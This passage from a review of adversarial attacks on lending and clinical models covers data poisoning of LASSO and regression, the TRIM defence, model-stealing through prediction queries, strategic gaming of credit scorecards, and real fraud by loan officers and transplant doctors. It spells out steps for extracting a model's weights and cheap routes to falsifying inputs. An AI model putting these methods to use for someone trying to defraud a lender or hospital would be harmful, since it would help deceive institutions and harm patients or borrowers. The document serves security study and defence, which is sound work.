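Li and colleagues gave their attacker the entire dataset, while the attack on the PDF detectors worked nearly as well with substitute data. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, proved that knowing the training data can make an enormous difference. Both of their attackers know the selection method and the statistical pattern the data follow. The data-aware attacker also sees the actual training cases before adding false ones, while the data-oblivious attacker must choose the false cases without seeing the real ones. An attacker succeeds if the false cases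 change which inputs LASSO selects.

The theorem holds for any number of false cases and any two success rates. For example, there is a dataset on which no data-oblivious attacker succeeds more than 1% of the time, while a data-aware attacker with the same number of false cases succeeds at least 99% of the time.

The proof relies on irrelevant inputs that come close to being selected by chance. Suppose there are 10,000 irrelevant inputs, and each has a one in 2,000 chance of matching the outcome so well in this sample that adding a few false cases would get it selected. The chance that at least one input is this vulnerable is about 99%. A data-aware attacker can find and target it, while a data-oblivious attacker has to guess, with a one in 2,000 chance of being right. Spreading the attack over many inputs doesn't help the data-oblivious attacker, because the rules limit the size of each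 false case.

Every attacker in the experiments used the same kind of false case, which had high values for one input and the outcome and average values for all other inputs. The attackers differed only in which input they chose. In two gene datasets, one covering 19,993 genes in 187 smokers and the other 5,748 genes in 171 patients, even an attacker who saw half the data could not identify the most vulnerable gene. Partial knowledge of the data helped much more with images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy.

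This is consistent with the PDF results. The PDF attacker wanted to raise the error rate and had only 114 keywords to work with, so a second sample of files provided most of the information needed. The gene attacker wanted to find one chance correlation among thousands, and these differ from sample to sample. A bank with 200 candidate inputs and 100,000 past loans has few chance correlations, so secrecy protects its data less than it protects a genetics laboratory's. The broker in the loan example also knows from the start which input to promote.

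The theorem gives modellers a reason to shorten the list of candidate inputs before they run LASSO, since each irrelevant candidate is another input that LASSO could select by accident. This is different from setting LASSO to select fewer inputs.

### Warfarin doses, loans and house prices

Poisoning can also distort the weights of the inputs that a model keeps. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on linear regressions, which predict a quantity instead of a yes-or-no outcome. One model predicted patients' weekly doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that causes bleeding if the dose is too high and fails to prevent clots if it is too low. The others predicted interest rates on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer platform, and the sale prices of houses. The attacks poisoned between 4% and 20% of the training data, which made up a third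 of the 1,400 records used from each dataset.

Their strongest attack starts with copies of real records and moves each outcome to the opposite end of its range, so that a patient on a high dose appears to need a very low one. It then uses the gradient to adjust the inputs and usually the outcome too, always within the range of the honest data. The table gives the changes in predicted warfarin doses when 20% of the training data were false:

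| Share of patients | Change in dose, LASSO | Change in dose, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | At least 37% | At least 32% |
| 75% | At least 93% | At least 88% |
| 50% | At least 139% | At least 151% |
| 25% | At least 224% | At least 274% |
| 10% | At least 359% | At least 460% |

Jagielski and colleagues call some of these figures averages in their text, but their detailed results list them as quantiles, so each figure is the smallest change within the given share of patients. An increase of 139% would raise the median dose from 30 mg a week to about 72 mg. Poisoning 8% of the data still changed half the patients' doses by about 75% or more.

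Ridge did slightly better than LASSO for the patients least affected and worse for the rest, which counts against a general rule that keeping more inputs protects a model from poisoning.

Poisoning harmed the loan model less than the house-price model. With 20% poisoning, the best attack on LASSO raised the typical error to about a fifth of the full range of interest rates, compared with about three-fifths of the range of house prices. Jagielski and colleagues suggested this was because a linear model fitted the loans badly to begin with, so false cases could not differ as much from the genuine ones.

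Poisoning a fifth of the data is a lot to ask of an attacker. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned only 2% of the warfarin data. Their attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a substitute dataset. The attack takes the patients with the most extreme doses, leaves their other details alone, and moves each dose to the opposite end of the permitted range. A dose counts as acceptable here if it is within 20% of the right one:

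| Model | Average error, honest data | Average error, 2% poisoned | Change in number of acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | −22% |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | −22% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | −11% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | +1% |

LASSO and ridge again did about equally badly. Huber regression, a linear model that gives large errors less weight, was hardly affected. But it did poorly against the attack that Jagielski and colleagues designed, and on house prices it was even less accurate than a poisoned ridge regression with no defence. A method that discounts a few extreme values can therefore still fail against false cases that look more like the genuine ones.

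### Trimming the training data

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM, which tries to fit the model to the honest cases only. If the bank believes that 100 of its 103 loans are honest, TRIM works as follows:

1. Choose 100 of the loans at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the model's error on all 103 loans.
3. Keep the 100 loans with the smallest errors and refit the model.
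4. Repeat the second and third steps until the total loss stops falling.

Against the paper's strongest attack, TRIM kept the error of ridge and LASSO within 1% of its level on honest data in all three datasets. TRIM also has a proven guarantee. If there is one false case for every five honest ones, and TRIM finds the best possible set of cases to keep, the average squared error on at least 80% of the honest cases is at most 1.25 times the original model's loss. However, TRIM may not find the best set, and the guarantee does not cover the remaining honest cases, which in a hospital could be patients with unusual needs.

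TRIM requires the number of false cases as an input. Jagielski and colleagues gave it the true number in their tests, which a bank would not have. Müller and colleagues found that too low a guess leaves false cases in the data, while too high a guess removes honest cases and makes the model less accurate. Their version, iTrim, tries a series of guesses and measures the error on the cases that remain. This error drops steeply while false cases are being removed, and iTrim stops when it levels off. On the warfarin data, iTrim brought the median error across seven models back to almost exactly its original level.

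The bend was easy to find because each false patient had a wildly wrong dose. The broker's three loans are much harder to spot, because each is only 1.6 standard deviations from the poisoned model's prediction. If the honest errors follow a bell curve, about seven of the 100 honest loans are at least that far off, so trimming three cases would probably remove honest loans and keep the broker's.

### Who can reach the training data

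The PDF detectors were trained on files collected from the internet, where anyone can plant a malicious file. A bank trains its model on its own loans, so a false loan enters the data only after the bank has approved it and waited to see whether the borrower repays. An attacker would need about 2,040 false loans to make up 2% of a dataset with 100,000 honest ones, and a broker with that many strange defaults would attract attention.

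Medical datasets are often much smaller. Christodoulou and colleagues' review of clinical prediction studies found a median of 1,250 patients, and about 26 false records would make up 2% of a dataset that size. In the study of 78 patients after brain surgery, two would be enough. Hospitals also pool their data. The warfarin dataset came from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% on average, so Müller and colleagues argued that a single dishonest contributor could add about as much false data as their own attack used. If contributors train a model jointly and use encryption to hide their records from each other, a dishonest contributor becomes a data-oblivious attacker. Deng and colleagues saw this as a security reason to keep records private.

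The damage also depends on how soon people notice the model's errors. Many doctors would notice a warfarin dose more than double the right one, because they test patients' blood and adjust the dose. A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so some errors in a lending model can go unnoticed for longer.

The risk of poisoning also depends on how often an institution retrains its model. Jagielski and colleagues expected poisoning to become easier as more systems update themselves from incoming data. A stroke score with published items and fixed points is not updated with new patients' data, so false records at one hospital cannot change it. If a bank refits its scorecard every few years, poisoned data can affect the scorecard only at each refit, and the bank's validators can inspect the new list of inputs before the bank uses the refitted scorecard.

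Validators who can read the scorecard would probably question a list of inputs that looked random. They might well accept declared debts in place of recorded debts, since both are sensible inputs for a lender. The bank could catch that change by refitting the model several times, leaving out a different broker's loans each time. Without the dishonest broker's three loans, LASSO would select recorded debts again, and the bank would know whose files to examine.

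## What attackers can learn and change in lending and medicine

An applicant who lies to a bank spends money and effort and risks getting caught, but a mathematical norm doesn't measure any of these. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) points out that each column of a table stands for a different attribute. For a lender or a hospital, the columns differ mainly in who supplies the value and who checks it.

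### Who supplies an input and who checks it

A loan model usually mixes figures from the applicant with figures from people who have no reason to help the applicant:

| Input | Who supplies it | Who can check it | What a false value takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending | The applicant | Nobody, unless the bank asks for account statements | A lower number on the form |
| Income | The applicant | The bank, from payslips or tax records | A forged payslip, and perhaps an employer who will confirm it |
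| Late payments | Other lenders, through a credit bureau | The bureau and the lender | An insider at one of them |
| Bankruptcy | A court | Anyone who can search the court's records | An insider at the court |

Someone who borrows under a stolen identity gets around all four checks because the records are true but belong to another person. Using more or fewer inputs does little to prevent this.

In a clinical model, staff enter most of the values:

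| Input | Who supplies it | Who can check it | What a false value takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | The patient | Often nobody | A false answer |
| Blood pressure | A nurse | Another nurse, by measuring again | A false entry |
| Blood test | A laboratory | The laboratory, if it kept the sample | A swapped sample or an edited record |
| Diagnosis code | A doctor or the billing office | The insurer's auditors | A different code that the notes can support |

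The person with the best opportunity to cheat a clinical model is therefore often a member of staff rather than the patient.

### Three inputs or twenty

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, built such differences into a theory of attacks on linear models. They gave each input its own cost per unit of change and assumed that the attacker wants the cheapest change that flips the decision. If the inputs are continuous quantities, the attacker needs to change only one of them, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost. It follows that

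cost of the cheapest attack = margin ÷ highest weight-to-cost ratio

This is the L1 distance with a separate price for each input.

Suppose an applicant falls 24 points short on each of three scorecards. The first uses late payments, length of credit history and declared monthly spending, which nobody checks. The second uses twenty inputs, all from outside records that cost at least $100 per point to falsify. The third is the same as the first, except that the bank checks declared spending against account statements.

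| Scorecard | Cheapest input to falsify | Cost per point | Cost of 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, spending unchecked | Declared spending | $2 | $48 |
| Twenty inputs from outside records | Any of the twenty | $100 | $2,400 |
| Three inputs, spending checked | Declared spending | $80 | $1,920 |

The first scorecard has the fewest inputs, and cheating it costs one-fiftieth as much as cheating the second. Checking one input removes most of the difference. The twenty-input scorecard would become as easy to cheat as the first if the bank added an unchecked input that cost $2 per point to fake. Since scorecards cap the points on each input, a real applicant might have to lie about several inputs.

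A short list of inputs still has an advantage, because the bank can examine each one closely. If each input had an independent 10% chance of a weakness the bank missed, a three-input model would have a 27% chance of containing at least one weak input, and a twenty-input model would have an 88% chance. But a weak input in the longer model would probably carry fewer points, so it would be less useful to a cheat.

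### Learning a model from its answers

An attacker has to know the weights to find the cheapest lie. Lowd and Meek showed how to work them out for a linear model with continuous inputs, using only yes-or-no decisions. In lending, the attacker would start with one application that the bank accepts and one that it refuses, then:

1. Change the entries of the refused application one at a time to match the accepted one. The decision must flip at some point, and the entry that flipped it has a weight other than zero.
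2. Adjust that entry, halving the range each time, until the application lies almost exactly on the threshold.
3. Move the same entry one unit away from the threshold, then find how far each of the other entries must move to bring the application back.

If $5,000 of extra income offsets one late payment, the attacker knows the weight of a late payment relative to income. Each input needs its own search, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

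Yes-or-no inputs are harder for an attacker because they can't be adjusted gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether such an input can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case when there are many inputs. But this gives little protection to a model with few inputs. Twelve yes-or-no inputs allow only 4,096 combinations, and an attacker who can query the model without limit could try them all.

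The attacker may not need to learn the model's whole boundary. For yes-or-no inputs where every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek gave a quick method that finds an attack with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from a case the model accepts, then repeatedly undoes a change from the attacker's original case, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the model still accepts the result. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the approach to some models with curved boundaries, also without learning the whole boundary.

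Copying a model is much easier if it returns probabilities. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used the fact that anyone can reverse the last step of a logistic regression. If p is the probability it returns, then

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

Each query therefore gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are normally enough. With two inputs it takes three:

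| Late payments | Debt ratio, on a common scale | Probability of repayment | ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.1% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 81.8% | 1.5 |

The constant is 2, the weight of a late payment is −1 and the weight of the debt ratio is −0.5. An attacker needs 13 queries to recover a model with twelve inputs. A scorecard has a weight for each band of an input instead of one for the whole input, so an attacker needs 37 queries for a scorecard with twelve inputs and four bands per input.

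Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on models they had trained themselves on the online prediction services of Amazon and BigML. They copied one logistic regression on Amazon with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. A decision tree on BigML, trained on a public dataset of German loan applicants, took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When the models returned only decisions, the attacks on neural networks and on regressions with several possible outcomes needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals more than 99% of the time.

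More complicated models take longer to copy. According to *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017), Tramèr's team needed 54,100 queries on average to make an exact copy of a neural network with 20 hidden units. At $0.50 per thousand queries, the lowest price Google allowed for such services in 2016, that would cost about $27, so complexity hardly protects a model that anyone can query online.

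A bank's model is better protected, because every query is a loan application in someone's name. A broker could send in 13 or 37 applications without attracting attention, but not 54,100. The bank will probably not reveal a probability, but if it sets interest rates by risk, every quote reveals something close to one. A broker could also settle for a rough copy of the network, which was good enough for the attackers in Zhang and colleagues' spam experiments.

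An attacker can learn how some simple models work without querying them. Anyone can look up the points in CHA2DS2-VASc, and a loan applicant whose refusal letter gives late payments as the main reason knows which input to try to change first.

Defenders of simple models reply that secrecy is weak protection for any model, so a lender gives up little by using one that is easy to copy. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) made this argument about credit scoring, where lenders often cite gaming as a reason to keep their methods secret. Information about a model may leak, outsiders can often infer it from the decisions, and regulators sometimes require openness. Tramèr and colleagues found that secrecy failed at every service they investigated. The argument is convincing for attackers who can query a model as often as they like or who know someone inside the bank,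 but less so for an ordinary applicant, who may apply two or three times and learn almost nothing about a complicated model.

### Applicants who respond to a known rule

Instead of hiding its rule, a lender can publish it and allow for the way applicants will respond. Hardt and colleagues called this problem strategic classification and described it as a game with two moves. The lender first commits to a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. An applicant with true inputs x then chooses the inputs y that maximise

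f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Acceptance in place of refusal is worth 2 to the applicant, who therefore changes the inputs only if this costs less than 2. The lender wants its decisions to be right for the applicants' original inputs.

Suppose that borrowers with savings above $5,000 repay and others do not. A loan is worth $200 to each applicant. Applicants can borrow money from a friend and leave it in the account while the bank checks the balance, which costs them $100 for every $1,000 they borrow.

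| True savings | If the bank requires $5,000 | If the bank requires $7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Refused | Refused |
| $4,000 | Borrows $1,000 and gets the loan | Refused |
| $6,000 | Gets the loan | Borrows $1,000 and gets the loan |
| $8,000 | Gets the loan | Gets the loan |

The bank makes a mistake with the lower requirement but not with the higher one. But the applicant with $6,000 now has to make their finances look better than they are to get a loan that the bank wants to make. The lender's payoff in this game doesn't include that burden.

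Hardt and colleagues proved that a lender can find a nearly optimal rule efficiently when the costs are separable, meaning that

c(x, y) = the larger of 0 and c₂(y) − c₁(x)

The first term in the subtraction depends only on where the applicant ends up, and the second only on where the applicant started. Savings fit this form. For costs in general, finding even a good approximation to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still starts from this result.

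Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It classified the reviews more accurately than a standard SVM, even when there was only a little gaming and the estimated costs were partly wrong. The data came from spam rather than lending, and the researchers simulated the gaming using their own cost function.

A lender can use this approach only if it has some idea how much money or effort each change takes, which is easier to estimate for three inputs than for two hundred. Raising the requirement also works only if the change takes some money or effort. If applicants could show any amount of savings without either, they would all meet whatever figure the bank chose. The bank would then have to verify the savings or drop them from the model, even if they had predicted repayment well in the past.

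Secrecy interferes with this defence. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines a lender that hides its rule, leaving applicants to respond to their own guess at it. The paper finds that the lender can be misled if it assumes these guesses are probably close and trains its model as if applicants knew the real rule. In the savings example, a bank that secretly required $7,000 would refuse the applicant with $6,000 who believed that $5,000 was enough.

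### Gaming an input or improving it

Hardt and colleagues used "gaming" to mean tactics that break no rules but bring an unintended advantage. In their example, a school admits pupils based partly on the number of books in their home, because this number correlates with success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Some changes to an input reflect real improvement rather than gaming or fraud. An applicant who pays off a debt for good gets a better score and also becomes a safer borrower. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' game judges everyone by their original inputs, so it treats this applicant like the one who borrowed from a friend. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) distinguishes gaming from improvement by giving each person a visible score and a hidden qualification, such as the ability to repay a loan. Gaming raises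 only the score, while improvement can change the qualification too.

| Input | Fraud | Gaming | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Forge a statement | Borrow from a friend for a week | Save money |
| Use of card limits | Hide a card | Pay the balance off for a day and borrow it back | Pay the balance off and keep it low |
| Late payments | Bribe someone at the bureau | No easy way | Pay on time for two years |

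Robust accuracy and the other standard measures do not distinguish between these columns. A model that barely responded to card balances would resist gaming, but it also would not raise the scores of people who had paid off their debts. The bank can often do better by changing how it measures the input, without adding more inputs. If it uses the average balance over twelve months instead of the balance on one day, an applicant has to keep the debt down for most of a year, so gaming takes nearly as much effort as improvement.

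### Billing codes and patient records

In American medicine, the clearest motive for manipulating a model is billing. A doctor or hospital sends the insurer a claim with codes for the patient's diagnoses and treatments, and the insurer's software helps decide whether to pay. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) described medical fraud as a $250 billion industry and upcoding as rampant. Upcoding means billing for a related but more expensive service than the one the patient received.

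Other practices fall between fraud and good administration. Finlayson and colleagues found that the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended billing for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure. Each of those codes is accurate, so an auditor who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong and could miss the omitted diagnosis.

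An attacker may want to help a patient rather than make money. Finlayson and colleagues imagined a doctor whose patient badly needs a strong painkiller, but the patient's insurer uses a model to refuse prescriptions to people at high risk of addiction. The doctor might add phrases or codes to the record that are known to lower the risk score. Finlayson and colleagues also noted that researchers had already demonstrated attacks on almost every type of model, including logistic regression, so a readable model would not remove the temptation.

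An earlier preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), suggested that upcoding is arguably already an adversarial attack, because it often depends on finding subtle combinations of codes. It also explained that outsiders find medical data hard to check because hundreds of companies supply record systems, with no shared way to authenticate an entry, and because specialists often disagree about the correct diagnosis. Someone who alters only borderline cases is therefore hard to catch.

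As a partial remedy, Finlayson and colleagues proposed that hospitals store a digital fingerprint of each image or test result when it is captured. Investigators could later compare it with the data that reached the model. This would expose changes made to a scan or blood test after capture, but not a diagnosis code that was misleading when the doctor entered it.

Researchers have also calculated attacks on patient records. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, trained a neural network to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, with an AUC of 0.91. The network used only 19 vital signs and laboratory values, but it received one value per hour for each over 48 hours, which gave an attacker 912 entries to change in each record.

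The attack searched for a small total change concentrated in a few entries. For more than half of the patients correctly predicted to survive, it could flip the prediction to death by changing about 3% of the entries (roughly 27), each by at most 15% of that measurement's range. Flipping a prediction from death to survival was harder. Predictions of survival were most sensitive to changes in sodium and carbon dioxide levels, and predictions of death to changes in creatinine, a sign of kidney function.

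These changes are small by the usual norms, but they would be difficult to make. An attacker would have to edit dozens of measurements in the hospital's own system, and few people could do so or would gain from it. Sun and colleagues intended their attack to show clinicians where an honest error could mislead the model. They did not attack a simple model for comparison. *SurvAttack* (2024) describes a more realistic attack on models that predict how long patients will live. It needs no access to the model's workings and takes account of how close the altered record is to the original in medical meaning.

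### Loan officers and transplant doctors

The best-documented manipulation of a credit score involved bank employees rather than applicants. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers typed in the data, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. It automatically refused any application rated worse than a fixed cut-off. Officers could not overrule a refusal, but they could change the entries and ask for a new rating.

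The loan officers also had a reason to change the inputs, because their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Most of them did not know that one of the bank's systems recorded every attempt. In one case, an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from a customer with debts of €23,000 and an income of €1,900 a month. It failed with a rating of 12, because the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. When the officer raised the debts to €19,000, the application failed again, so the officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

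When the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the extra attempts moved with it. Applications first rated 12 had passed before the change and failed after it, and officers now scored them 0.83 more times on average. Some of this could have been honest correction of typing errors, but honest corrections should not make loans riskier. Berg and colleagues compared the share of borrowers who defaulted within a year among loans accepted exactly at the cut-off:

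| Period | Cut-off | Defaults, one or two attempts | Defaults, more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until December 2008 | 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| From January 2009 | 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The number of attempts made no significant difference at other ratings. Quick attempts and reductions in a customer's debts or expenses were also associated with more defaults.

The officers changed the inputs that were easy to change. Among applications that had first failed, the part of the rating that combined income, expenses, assets and debts rose significantly, while the credit bureau's score and the customer's account history did not. Officers needed documents to add income or assets but could reduce debts by leaving some out. They also made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that branch staff could not edit. This evidence comes from a single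 bank, but it agrees with the scorecard example, in which the checks on the inputs mattered far more than the number of inputs.

The officers were in effect querying the model without limit, and they found the threshold by trial and error, much as Lowd and Meek's method does. In the journal version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues mention another case of false inputs, misstated debt-to-income ratios in mortgages that lenders had packaged and sold to investors.

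A clinical case came to light in Germany in 2012, when investigators found that doctors at several hospitals had falsified data to move their patients up the waiting list for liver transplants. The list used the MELD score, which estimates the risk of death from three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin and creatinine are waste products that build up when the liver and kidneys fail, and the INR measures how slowly blood clots. Dialysis lowers creatinine, so the rules assigned the maximum creatinine value of 4 to patients who had recently had dialysis twice in a week. A laboratory could have confirmed all three test results, but the dialysis depended on the doctor's word, and some of the doctors reported dialysis that had never taken place. For a patient with a creatinine of 1, that false statement adds 9.57 × ln 4, or about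 13 points, on a scale that runs from 6 to 40.

These cases were ordinary fraud, and none involved a computed adversarial example, which is a change that a program calculates to fool the model. The loan officers could see a new rating after every attempt, and the transplant doctors could read the formula, so neither group needed a program. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had found an attack using adversarial examples in health care, although cruder manipulation was extremely common. Their statement is weak evidence about the years since, and a successful attack could leave a record that looked normal.

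## Simple models and deep networks under the same attacks

Deep networks are considered fragile mostly because of results in image recognition, where a change too small to see can turn a right answer into a wrong one. But Goodfellow and colleagues made a logistic regression misclassify handwritten digits in the same way, so results on images don't by themselves show that simple models are safer. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model with the same attack on the same inputs, and researchers have made few such comparisons with loans or patient records.

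### Networks with thousands of pixels

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, gives a network 150,528 inputs, three colour values per pixel. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how the number of inputs affects a network's vulnerability.

Their argument starts before training, when the software sets a network's weights to random numbers. If a unit in the network adds up d inputs, the software gives each weight a typical size of about 1/√d, which keeps the sum at about the same size however many inputs there are. This works because random weights partly cancel out. An attacker can prevent the cancellation by moving each input by ε in whichever direction its weight favours, so that all d contributions add up:

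change in output ≈ d × (1/√d) × ε = √d × ε

Quadrupling the number of inputs therefore doubles the damage. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected the damage to grow in proportion to d because they had not allowed for the smaller weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d rule holds at the start of training for a wide class of deep networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

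For a loan model with 28 columns, the rule gives a ratio of √(150,528 ÷ 28), or about 73, between the two kinds of network. However, this is the ratio for an L-infinity attacker. The same theorem gives very different ratios for attackers with other budgets:

| Attacker's budget, the same for both networks | Damage to the image network compared with the loan network |
|---|---|
| L-infinity | About 73 times as much |
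| L2 | About the same |
| L1 | About one seventy-third |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reported the √d rule for every norm because they let the L1 and L2 budgets grow with the size of the image. Bao and colleagues later adopted this scaling to compare models with different numbers of inputs. With a fixed budget, the theorem shows only that large networks start out weak against small changes to every input.

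Training could in principle remove this weakness, so the researchers also tested trained networks. They enlarged 32-by-32-pixel photographs to sizes up to 256 by 256 by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed the same, but vulnerability grew with the number of pixels, even though the copies added no new information. Stronger adversarial training weakened this effect and eventually removed it, but accuracy on ordinary photographs then began to fall.

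The √d rule applies less strongly to logistic regression. A fitted regression can split one weight among several copies of an input without raising the total weight, as with the two documents that reported the same debts. The starting weights also matter less, because a logistic regression on ordinary loan data normally reaches the same solution wherever training begins. The rule is therefore a reason to worry about large networks, but only a weak reason to remove inputs from a regression.

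Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used adversarial training on about 80,000 real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, training some networks on the originals and others on shrunken copies. The networks that saw the full-size photographs achieved a much better balance of accuracy and robustness, so removing inputs was not the best defence for them. Shrinking a photograph discards detail that helps to tell objects apart, much as a short scorecard can discard evidence about a borrower.

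Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds and food and on AI-generated images, each at four sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For each network, they measured the average squared change per pixel that an attacker needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell by a factor of about six for food and more than twenty for the AI-generated images as the pictures grew.

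Whether larger pictures are harder to attack again depends on how the change is measured. The largest pictures have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so a smaller change per pixel can still be a larger change in total. For the most robust networks, the total L2 change needed rose by a factor of about 2.6 for food, 1.6 for seeds and 1.3 for the AI-generated images. An attacker with a fixed limit on L2 change would therefore have found the large pictures harder to attack. But for an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image network, the total L2 change needed on the AI-generated images fell by almost half.

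Some theorists' proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any model with enough inputs don't apply to real pictures. The proofs assume that the cases in each class are spread widely through a space with many dimensions, where nearly every point lies close to a boundary. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real pictures occupy a smaller and smaller part of the space as the number of pixels grows. The researchers left open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks makes large pictures easier to attack.

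A network that learns a more complex function can be harder to fool. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) kept the inputs the same and adjusted how complex a function each network tended to learn. They used versions of CLIP, an image network from OpenAI, and either smoothed the response of its units or rescaled the signals between its layers. Under a PGD attack, the ResNet-50 version with no smoothing classified 41% of photographs correctly, compared with 27% for the smoothest version. For a transformer, accuracy under attack rose from 17% at the simplest setting to 33% at the most complex.

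There were exceptions. ResNet-101, a larger network, resisted gradient attacks best with slight smoothing, and an attack that used the network's scores instead of its gradient gave no consistent ranking. Smoothing may also have helped the attacker, since a gradient is a better guide to a smooth function than to a jagged one. Some of the difference would then come from how well the attack worked rather than how robust the network was. Every network took the same number of pixels as input, so the experiment concerns models with simple formulas, not models with few inputs.

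### Three models of the same loans

The most direct comparison in lending comes from *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers and a transformer designed for tables to predict which borrowers would repay in full. All three models used the same inputs from 396,030 loans on the Lending Club platform.

The attacks could change only what an applicant might plausibly misstate, namely income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance on credit cards and similar accounts, the share of the credit limit in use, the purpose of the loan and the postcode. FGSM and PGD probably changed only the first four, because the researchers did not allow an applicant to be one-tenth in a different postcode. Two other attacks worked differently. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's threshold,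 while the salt-and-pepper attack pushes some entries to their highest or lowest values at random and swaps some categories. The table gives AUCs for models without adversarial training:

| Model | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |

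Of the three models, logistic regression lost the most under FGSM, the transformer under DeepFool, and the neural network under random corruption. The differences between them are small.

Even these small differences may not be reliable. The researchers published a second set of averages for the same models and attacks, and the DeepFool results were considerably different. In one set, the neural network caught 75% of defaulters and the transformer caught 51%. In the other, the neural network caught 64% and the transformer caught 60%.

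PGD did no more damage than FGSM to the logistic regression, because FGSM is already the best L-infinity attack on a linear model. The two attacks' results on the transformer also matched to three decimal places. This suggests that the transformer behaved almost like a linear model when only a few financial figures changed, which may be why both models lost similar amounts of performance.

Since all three models used the same inputs, the study tests the type of model, not the choice of inputs. It also shows how much the results depend on which inputs an attacker can change. In a preliminary test, the attacks could change every input by the same amount, and the AUC fell to 0.78 under FGSM and 0.74 under PGD. The researchers most likely ran this test on the neural network, whose AUC stayed at about 0.87 when the attacks could change only the applicant's own entries. Protecting the other inputs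 therefore preserved roughly 0.09 to 0.13 of AUC, while switching between the three types of model changed the result under FGSM by about 0.01. A bank protects an input in this way when it gets the figure from a credit bureau instead of the applicant.

The size of the lies is harder to interpret because the limit on them depends on the highest income in the data rather than on what a loan officer would believe. The researchers rescaled each input to run from 0 to 1, then let FGSM and PGD move it by 0.1. The average income was about $74,000, but the highest in the raw data was about $8.7 million. They removed implausible values before scaling, but even if the highest remaining income was $500,000, an applicant could add $50,000 to the true figure.

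### Attacks that identify the defaulters

Adversarial training produced results that look too good, since falsifying details such as income should not make it easier for a bank to tell good borrowers from bad ones. A transformer trained on FGSM attacks reached an AUC of 0.980 on loan applications altered by FGSM, although no model exceeded 0.906 on unaltered applications.

The researchers explained that FGSM shifts each input by a fixed amount, and the trained model learns to recognise the shift. Their results suggest a further reason, which is that the attacks altered only the loans that ended in default. For each model, the share of repaid loans classified correctly was exactly the same with and without the FGSM, PGD and DeepFool attacks. If only defaulted loans were shifted, a model could raise its score by detecting the shift.

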